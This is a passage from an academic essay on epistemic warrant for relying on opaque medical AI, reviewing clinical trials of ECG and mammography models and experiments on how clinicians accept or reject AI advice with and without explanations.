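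Doctors received an alert for every flagged patient, so the alert alone can't explain how they chose which of these patients to scan. They must have combined it with other evidence, perhaps advice from cardiologists, whom they consulted more often after an alert. They seem to have done this fairly well without knowing the network's basis for its alerts, which is encouraging for reliabilists, although Tsai and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

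*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* pools these two trials with a smaller one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Across the three trials, the alerts raised the rate of new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%).

An AI model can help find liver disease from an ECG. *Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis* (Boateng and Duong, 2026) summarises DULCE, a trial of the model with 15,596 adults in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The model's alerts raised the rate of new diagnoses of advanced liver disease within 180 days from 0.5% to 1.0%. Mayo Clinic, where researchers developed the model, explains that liver scarring can increase local pressure and so affect the heart. That explanation makes the result less surprising, but a doctor couldn't use it to work out what to look for in the trace.

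Defenders of understanding-based views can reply that the doctors relied on these alerts only to decide that a patient should have another test. The doctors then concluded that a heart was weak from the ultrasound scan, which cardiologists understand. That's true, but even this modest reliance had no match in the grounds. Anyone who says that a match is always necessary must also say that the doctors in EAGLE were not warranted in treating an alert as a reason to scan, which is hard to believe given the trial's results.

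### An alert that no scan can confirm

The reply is weaker against *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a trial involving 39 physicians and 15,965 patients in Taiwan. The trial tested a network that predicts from an ECG whether a hospital patient is likely to die soon, which no scan can confirm. Doctors received a warning when a patient in the intervention group had a risk score above the 95th percentile for an earlier population. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group.

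Doctors gave flagged patients more intensive care when they saw the warning, but Lin and colleagues say they haven't fully established how the warnings reduced deaths. Nobody can explain what the network detected, either. Control-group patients whom the network rated high-risk were also more likely to die of cancer and sepsis, so a doctor who assumed the warning was about the heart because it came from an ECG would have misunderstood what it predicted.

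The result needs to be replicated. The confidence interval for the reduction in the risk of death runs from only 1% to 30%, and several of the researchers may profit from sales of the algorithm. Tsai's trial found no difference in deaths, though it lasted only 30 days and used alerts about the ejection fraction. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, includes no other randomised trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

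### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. The risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read the mammogram. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI procedure reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

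A radiologist can judge a marked area by looking at it, but she can't check the system's decision that a mammogram needs only one reader in the same way. If that decision is wrong, the error may go unnoticed for a year or more. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

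*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance that the new procedure would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the procedure passed narrowly. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the raw numbers (82 against 93), but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

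Screening also detected 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms did not increase. These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, screening would still have detected 78% of its cancers, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. The benefit to the women depends on how many of the extra cancers would otherwise have harmed them.

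MASAI is good evidence that hospitals can rely on the system to decide which mammograms need a second reader. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it doesn't justify removing the first reader.

### Why a trial tests a policy

Researchers in these trials counted outcomes anyone can understand, such as cancers and deaths. They didn't need to know what a model's judgments were based on, just as people who test drugs don't need to know how the drugs work. But EAGLE tested a policy, namely whether sending these alerts to these doctors about these patients was better than not sending them, and its success warrants adopting the same policy in similar clinics.

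Doctors were sensible to order heart scans after an alert, but they weren't warranted in believing any particular alert. If all the diagnoses came from scans, only about 39% of the patients whom doctors scanned after an alert had an ejection fraction of 50% or less. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that about 22% had one of 40% or less. A doctor who told each of these patients that they had a weak heart would have been wrong more often than right.

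A trial's average also may not show what happened to individuals. Lin's team found about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but the result would have been the same whether the warnings had saved seven people and harmed nobody, or had saved twelve and led to treatment that killed five.

A disappointing trial also does not prove that an algorithm is inaccurate. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 British general practices either to get AI stethoscopes, which record heart sounds and a simple ECG, or to continue as usual. After a year, the practices with stethoscopes had not diagnosed significantly more heart failure. But they had used them for only 12,725 examinations among 701,933 registered patients, or fewer than two for every 100 patients. Greater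 use was associated with more diagnoses, although doctors may have used the stethoscope mainly on patients they already suspected of having heart disease. The trial is evidence against simply handing out the stethoscopes, but it provides little evidence about whether doctors should trust their results.

To rely on a single verdict, a doctor needs the model's record among patients like hers, which a laboratory test of the model may not supply. Tsai's network wrongly flagged 10.9% of patients without a low ejection fraction in the earlier test. In the trial it flagged only about 9% of all patients, so its false alarm rate was almost certainly lower.

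*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, notes that neither EAGLE nor Tsai's trial was designed to measure whether diagnosis later benefited patients. Earlier diagnosis is probably good for people with a treatable condition, but the reason to think so comes from other medical knowledge.

### Race in an X-ray

Accurate detection can also be alarming when no one knows what it is based on. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists widely believe is almost impossible. On X-rays, the networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, and they still did well on images from other hospitals.

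The team tried hard to find out how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index, breast density and recorded diseases each predicted it far less well than the images did. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole image, and they still succeeded after the researchers had filtered images until no anatomy was visible. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of race from ultrasound videos of the heart carried over poorly to another institution and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues found no such explanation for X-rays.

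A network trained to detect disease from X-rays might also infer patients' race from them and use it without anyone noticing. If the network learned from doctors who had missed the disease more often in Black patients, it might label those patients healthy too often, and testing it against the same doctors' diagnoses wouldn't reveal the problem. Leaving race out of the records wouldn't prevent this. Using other kinds of data might not either, since Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

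The race networks are no more opaque than the ones that detect weak hearts, so opacity can't be the reason to worry about them. In EAGLE, a scan could show whether an alert was right, whatever the network had used to produce it. To rule out the danger with race, researchers need an equally good measure of disease and enough patients from each group. About 96% of DULCE's patients were White. At the trial's overall rates, only about five of the roughly 620 others would have received a new diagnosis, which is too few for the hospital to tell whether the liver model works equally well for everyone.

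A reliabilist can therefore say that the remedy is a better track record, broken down by race. But people had to learn that networks can detect race from X-rays before they knew how much that breakdown mattered. They learned which tests to run by knowing something about what a model might base its judgments on.

### Learning the machine's category afterwards

Cappelen and Dever hoped that people could acquire an AI's alien concepts, and chess players may have begun to do so. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself without human supervision. They extracted concepts from it that seemed to go beyond what chess players already knew, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters became better at solving these positions. The sample is very small, and the improvement doesn't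 show that the players would win more games, but the experiment suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge.

Neural networks can also tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph, while ophthalmologists do no better than chance. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise features they had discovered with the help of such a network, and the doctors' performance improved greatly. Patients already know their sex, so the skill has no obvious use, but the doctors' answers were easy to check.

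A more useful example comes from Ziad Obermeyer, who had earlier led the study of the algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, trained a network on 262,554 Swedish ECGs to predict sudden cardiac death within a year. They tested it on patient data they had locked away until a journal provisionally accepted their paper. The network picked out a high-risk group, 2.2% of the sample, who died suddenly at a rate of 7.0% a year, compared with 4.6% for patients with a very low ejection fraction, the sign doctors usually look for. Doctors' usual test had failed to flag 86% of the network's high-risk group.

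The team then wanted to know what the network had detected. A heat map could show only which part of the trace mattered, so they built a second network that generates artificial ECGs. It started with a real low-risk patient's heartbeat and changed the trace step by step to keep raising the first network's risk estimate. Most of the changes were signs that cardiologists already associated with heart disease. But in one of the twelve views of the heart in a standard ECG, the sharp dip after the main spike had turned into a slurred slope, which the researchers believe nobody had described before.

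They turned the slur into a number and found that it predicted sudden death in Swedish and American patients, even after allowing for standard ECG measurements. The pattern in a smaller Taiwanese sample was similar but not statistically significant. They suspect that scar tissue spread through the heart scatters the electrical signal, and heart scans from a few patients provided some preliminary support.

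So cardiologists can now learn at least part of the network's category, though probably only part, because the slur adds about as much to a prediction as one sign they already knew. A doctor who knows about the slur can ask whether a badly placed electrode might have produced it, and researchers can investigate its cause, which would be hard to do with only a risk score.

This understanding came after the track record and depended on it. Obermeyer and colleagues had good reason to look for a new sign because the network already predicted deaths well, and they showed that the slur was worth noticing by checking it against more deaths. If people had to share a network's grounds before relying on it at all, the researchers would have had no warrant for taking this one seriously enough to look.

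Doctors still don't know whether to give these patients defibrillators, implanted devices that can stop a dangerous heart rhythm. High-risk patients who already had one were 54% less likely to die suddenly than the researchers expected. But doctors had chosen these patients for the device, and the patients may have differed from the others in ways that weren't recorded. Obermeyer's team wants a randomised trial to settle the question, even though anyone who knows where to look can now see the sign.

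## How clinicians use AI advice, with and without explanations

An accurate model may do little for patients if doctors overrule it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Researchers have studied how doctors handle AI advice by deliberately making some of it wrong. In several of these experiments, some doctors also saw explanations, so the results bear on the argument that people must share the concepts behind a verdict to notice when it is wrong.

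### Switching and keeping

Appropriate reliance combines two abilities, following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and a person can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to measure them separately in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Researchers then calculate two rates, here called the switching rate and the keeping rate:

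switching rate = cases where she changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one / all cases where she began wrong and the AI was right

keeping rate = cases where she kept her right answer / all cases where she began right and the AI was wrong

Two measures of how people use AI advice are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, decides whether each shows cancer, and then sees an AI's verdicts.

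| Her first answer | AI's verdict | Scans | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 830 | 830 |
| Wrong | Right | 100 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **930** |

Her switching rate is 60% and her keeping rate is 80%. The advice raises her accuracy from 88% to 93%, but the AI alone is also 93% accurate. If she always chose correctly between her own answer and the AI's, her accuracy would be 98%.

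Suppose the hospital adds explanations, which make her follow the AI more often whether or not it is right. Her switching rate rises to 80% and her keeping rate falls to 60%. She now gets 940 scans right, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. With a worse AI, which was right in 50 cases where she was initially wrong and wrong in 100 where she was initially right, the same change would have lowered her score from 940 to 930. So when explanations improve accuracy, it may only be because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right.

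In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher switching rate than explanations that only listed features. But people who saw examples had a lower keeping rate than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made participants follow advice more, with no sign that this effect depended on whether the advice was right.

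*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews other ways to measure appropriate reliance and finds little research on whether they are valid across different fields. To calculate the switching and keeping rates, we also need to know what people answered before they saw the advice. In several of the best-known medical experiments, doctors saw the case and the advice together, so we can only compare how well they did with good and bad advice.

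### Following wrong advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short patient description and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions each doctor saw were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

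Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI. But where doctors thought the advice came from made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Wrong advice made both groups of doctors much less accurate. Doctors' stated opinions of AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

About 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% gave the right one both times. Gaube and colleagues call these groups susceptible and critical. But if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of getting each of these cases right, about 25% would fail twice and 25% would succeed twice, so two cases are too few to show whether a particular radiologist is susceptible or was just unlucky. The other doctors did worse, with 42% failing twice and 17% succeeding twice. Because nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice,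 we also can't tell how many of these errors the doctors would have made anyway.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations despite contrary information. Psychologists first described it in aviation. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

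*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

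The radiologists are harder to blame because the system rated the first 10 mammograms correctly. A system that errs 30% of the time, as this one did afterwards, has only about a 3% chance of getting 10 in a row right, so the short track record they saw was very misleading. But the radiologists also had the mammograms in front of them, and most could presumably have rated many of these correctly on their own.

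AI advice can affect how closely doctors look at an image as well as what they conclude. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. A doctor who sees the AI's verdict first may therefore think she has checked it without having looked closely at the image.

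False alarms from AI seem to mislead inexperienced doctors most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced doctors rated these scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% with it. Very experienced doctors rated them as unremarkable in 63% of readings both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

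Unlike these tools, a chatbot can give its reasons in fluent medical language. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

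Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

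Newer chatbots make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o did, so doctors who rely on them should be more accurate overall. But this doesn't make the doctors better at catching the mistakes that remain, and it might make them worse at it, since people who rarely find errors have less reason to keep looking.

### Wasting good advice

Doctors can also gain too little from an AI that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. On its own, the model scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

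*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this happens. In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history or both. Most of the conditions had no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

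The AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. When they saw its estimates, their own moved towards the AI's, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced accuracy when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so the radiologists knew how to use information that the AI lacked.

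Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists' behaviour best fitted a model in which they gave the AI's estimate too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

These mistakes can push a radiologist in opposite directions. Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 9, and the radiologist sees a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. An AI then returns a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 9. As with the patient who was losing weight, her new estimate should depend on whether the AI's result already reflects the shadow she saw. She should raise it to 80% if it doesn't and stay at 31% if it does.

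Now suppose she always gives the AI's advice half its proper weight. Weights of evidence add as logarithms, so she multiplies the odds by 3, the square root of 9, instead of by 9. She ends at odds of 4 to 3, or 57%, in both situations. That is much too low when the AI has found something new and much too high when it hasn't. Telling her to trust the AI more would fix the first error but worsen the second.

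These results support part of the argument that doctors need to know an AI's grounds to combine its verdict with their own evidence. The radiologists did combine the evidence badly, and knowing what the AI had responded to might have helped. But Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimates. The hospital can use the AI's estimate to choose between them, without anyone needing to know the AI's grounds. The MASAI trial used risk scores in a more cautious version of this approach.

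### Heat maps and a biased model

If doctors often can't tell good advice from bad, they may need to see what the advice is based on. American regulators have asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, partly so that clinicians can review it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether this works. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. In three cases they received predictions from an ordinary AI model, and in three others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw a heat map for each prediction.

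Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. Heat maps reduced the loss by about 2 points, but this difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

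The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Its heat map plainly highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

Defenders of understanding-based views can fairly reply that these clinicians didn't understand the model. To understand it, they would have had to see a highlighted collarbone, realise that bones reveal age, and guess that the model was using age in place of disease. A sentence such as "this patient is over 80" might have worked much better. Jabbour herself said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The experiment is good evidence against relying on heat maps to expose biased models, but weaker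 evidence against explanations in general.

Heat maps have added little for specialists who have good AI advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps, but the last increase was not significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they assessed, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

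Less specialised doctors may gain more. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors were most accurate when advice labelled as coming from an AI included marks on the X-ray, and those who weren't radiologists benefited considerably. But all the advice in that experiment was correct, so we can learn from it that marks help doctors accept good advice, but not whether they help doctors reject bad advice.

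### Explanations made from human concepts

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a network's output, but not which feature in that part the network used. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap. If a heat map highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume the network used that feature. It might instead have used a ruler or ink mark in the same part of the photograph.

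Researchers have tried to fill the gap with explanations that name human concepts. One method uses concept activation vectors to look for a concept in a trained network. At each stage of processing, the network represents an image as a long list of numbers. To look for "black dots", researchers collect images of moles with and without them, record the network's numbers for each image, and find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept activation vector, **v**, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the images with dots.

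They then test whether the network's melanoma score depends on that direction. If **h** is the list of numbers for one image and *s* is the melanoma score that the network calculates from it, then:

sensitivity = ∇*s*(**h**) · **v**

The sensitivity is the rate at which the score changes as the numbers move in the direction of **v**. If moving them by 0.1 raises the score from 0.60 to 0.63, the sensitivity is about 0.3. Researchers often repeat the test on many images. If the sensitivity is positive for 90 of 100 melanomas, they may conclude that black dots generally make the network more likely to return "melanoma".

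That conclusion can be mistaken. Suppose most of the images with black dots came from a clinic with a brighter camera. The vector would then point partly towards dots and partly towards brightness, and the network might be responding only to the brightness. The label "black dots" would be wrong even though the calculation was correct. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing, as far as possible, images that differ only in the dots.

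The other main method, the concept bottleneck model, builds the concepts in from the start. One part of the model gives the image a score for each of a list of concepts, and another part calculates the verdict from those scores alone:

image → concept scores → verdict

This is useful in practice because, if the model scores black dots as present and a dermatologist sees none, she can set that score to zero and check whether the verdict changes.

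Even here, the concept on the screen may not be quite the one the model uses. Suppose the model scores black dots at 0.9 when a surgeon has drawn on the skin and at 0.7 when nobody has. The screen shows "black dots" both times, but the second part of the model can use the difference to detect the ink. Surgeons tend to mark moles that worry them, so this would improve the model's performance in testing. Researchers call this leakage. They can prevent this form of it by passing only "yes" or "no" for each concept to the second part of the model, but the ink could still be the reason for a "yes".

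An explanation in human concepts can be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached its verdict. Even a faithful explanation may not give a good reason for the verdict. For example, a bottleneck model might base its verdict on black dots, and correctly report this, when the patient's dots are harmless.

### A system that uses dermatologists' terms

Chanda and colleagues built a system much like a bottleneck model. They had 14 dermatologists look at 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles and label features that the profession already uses, such as thick lines or black dots near the edge. The system learned to detect these features, and it diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that are characteristic of melanoma. It then names the features and outlines where it found them.

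Using human concepts didn't make the system less accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. It also focused much more on the mole and less on the surrounding skin. To test the outlines for faithfulness, the researchers scrambled the pixels that seemed important and measured how much the output changed. This can confirm that the system used a certain area, but not that it detected black dots there.

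The researchers then asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images in three phases: alone, with the system's verdicts, and with verdicts and explanations. Average balanced accuracy was 66.2% alone (for the 109 clinicians in that comparison), 72.3% with verdicts and 73.2% with explanations as well. The last increase was not significant, but clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% with explanations, and their trust in the system rose by about 18%. Everyone saw the explanations last, so growing familiarity with the system may account for some of these increases.

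Higher trust would be welcome if clinicians trusted the system more when it was more likely to be right, but there is little evidence that they did. In the last phase, the screen also displayed how certain the system was. Clinicians' average trust was 6.95 when that certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low. Their agreement with the system's wrong verdicts rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although the increase could be due to chance.

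We can estimate from these figures how well the clinicians chose which verdicts to overrule. Suppose the system was right about 81 of every 100 images they saw, as in its own test. Without explanations, they would have overruled about 16 of the 81 correct verdicts and 7 of the 19 wrong ones; with explanations, about 14 correct verdicts and 6 wrong ones. Like the radiologist in the invented example, they seem to have followed the AI a little more often with explanations, whether or not it was right. In both phases, they would have done better if they had never overruled the system.

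This tests more directly than the heat maps did whether shared concepts help people notice mistakes. The clinicians knew the concepts and could check whether the features were there, but the explanations didn't clearly make them better at catching errors. One reason may be that an explanation encourages people to look for the features it names, and they may then find them in an ambiguous image.

Later results are a little more encouraging. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a 2025 experiment with 76 dermatologists and 16 images. Explanations of the same kind raised the dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with an ordinary AI system, a significant increase this time. We would need separate results for the AI's right and wrong verdicts to know whether the dermatologists had become better at judging its advice.

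Perhaps the most interesting result for the question of shared concepts concerns the clinicians themselves. Chanda and colleagues compared the features that different people named for the same image, using a score that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap:

overlap = 2 × features named by both / (features named by one + features named by the other)

If one dermatologist names two features and another names three, with one in common, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The overlap averaged 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the system. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment, but it might be better to say that the system disagreed with clinicians about as much as they disagreed with each other.

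These averages include pairs who gave different diagnoses, and a clinician who has named one convincing feature may not list the rest. Still, people with the same training and vocabulary often gave quite different grounds for their judgments of the same mole. If we are warranted in relying on a dermatologist only when her grounds match ours, dermatologists should be much more reluctant to rely on each other than they are.

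### Radiologists at work

Doctors in an experiment know they are being studied, and no patient is waiting. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) instead reports on radiologists observed at work in three departments of a large American hospital, where they used AI tools to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first impressions and came without explanations, which left the radiologists less certain.

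Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. They had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to what they knew. Radiologists in the other two departments looked at the results but mostly set them aside, which is nearly the reverse of automation bias. This suggests that doctors with real patients may need some way to make sense of an opaque result before they will use it. But that need concerns what persuades doctors, and they may be setting aside results that are better than their own judgments.

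Radiologists may also become more accepting of AI advice over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the tool finds one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and highlights the suspicious area. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported in the first year, but 12% by the second.

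The radiologists might have learned from experience that the tool was usually right, or they might have begun checking it less carefully, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that their figures fit both explanations. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same while each radiologist read nearly twice as many of these scans a month, so there is no sign of disaster. But telling the two explanations apart would require knowing which of the reported clots were real, and only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, by which time a clot may have dissolved.

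Radiologists can also agree with a tool equally often while using it very differently. The researchers knew how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the tool's alerts, which is a rough sign of interest in them. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts accepted 81% of the reported clots, as did those who did it for about 45%. Those in between, at about 26%, accepted 91%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group were bypassing the tool, while the 45% group were examining its findings closely.

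Studies of chatbots in real clinics are only beginning. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, most earlier trials of diagnostic chatbots used written cases rather than live consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also from 2026, tested a chatbot with real patients and looked for signs that doctors were copying its assessments. A program built to distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it performed little better than chance. This suggests that doctors weren't simply copying, but they could rely heavily on a chatbot that mostly agreed with them and still write the notes they would have written without it.

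In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers pay too much attention to trust, reliance and accuracy at the AI's own task, because these measures often don't show when an AI is useful to clinicians. For example, the clot-detection tool could help a patient by moving an urgent scan up the queue, even if the radiologist would have found the clot without any advice.

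### Relying well and having warrant

The switching and keeping rates depend on whether doctors reach the right answer, whatever their reasons. Suppose the hospital's model wrongly returns "cancer" for two similar patients. One doctor follows the verdict because she has read the results of the 10,000 tests and can find nothing against it. Another rejects it because he dislikes computers. A researcher would record her as relying too much and him as relying appropriately, even though she was warranted in following the model and he was right only by luck.

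Experimenters also make the advice wrong often, so that they have enough errors to study. The advice was wrong in a quarter of cases for the doctors in Gaube's study and in half for the doctors who received flawed recommendations from ChatGPT. At a 30% error rate, the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment would get about 62% of mammograms right. With a tool that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would get about 77% right if they behaved the same way. Habitually following advice can therefore be reasonable in a hospital that has tested its tools properly, even if it is a bad policy in the laboratory.

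These experiments are still relevant to reliabilists because they support Schmidt and Blatt's warning that a system's accuracy may not carry over to its users. The melanoma system was right about 81% of the time, but the clinicians who used it were right only about 73% of the time. A hospital that quotes only the system's accuracy is therefore not reporting how reliable its doctors' beliefs are.

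In the heat map experiments, clinicians who saw a highlighted collarbone had evidence that the model was judging pneumonia by something other than the lungs. If they could have worked this out, they weren't justified in following the model, just as Goldman's Jones wasn't justified in trusting his memories when he ignored evidence against them. If they didn't know how to interpret a heat map, it is less clear that they ignored any evidence, and clinicians who never saw one certainly didn't. An explanation can therefore remove doctors' warrant for following a bad verdict without changing what they do.

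These results weaken one reason for thinking that warrant requires understanding, which is that people who understand a verdict will notice when it is wrong. So far, clinicians given explanations have mostly noticed about as many errors as clinicians without them. But the results don't refute the view. Its defenders can say that most of these clinicians lacked warrant either way, because a few highlighted pixels or the words "black dots" gave them very little understanding of the system.

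A better experiment would compare explanations with the evidence reliabilists recommend. Some doctors would see an explanation of each verdict, others the model's track record among similar patients, and others both. Researchers could then measure how well each group switched to the model's verdict when it was right and kept their own when it was wrong. If the track record worked best, hospitals would have a good reason to show it to doctors. But someone who thinks understanding is part of warrant itself, and not just a way to catch mistakes, could accept that result without changing her mind.

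## Lending and the duty to give reasons

A lender that refuses an application rarely finds out whether it made a mistake, and the applicant may be the only person who wants to know. In medicine, a doctor who doubts a model's output can often order another test, and her patient wants the right answer as much as she does. American and European law both entitle rejected loan applicants to some explanation, but it isn't obvious that this right bears on whether the lender was warranted in relying on its model.

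### From an application to a score

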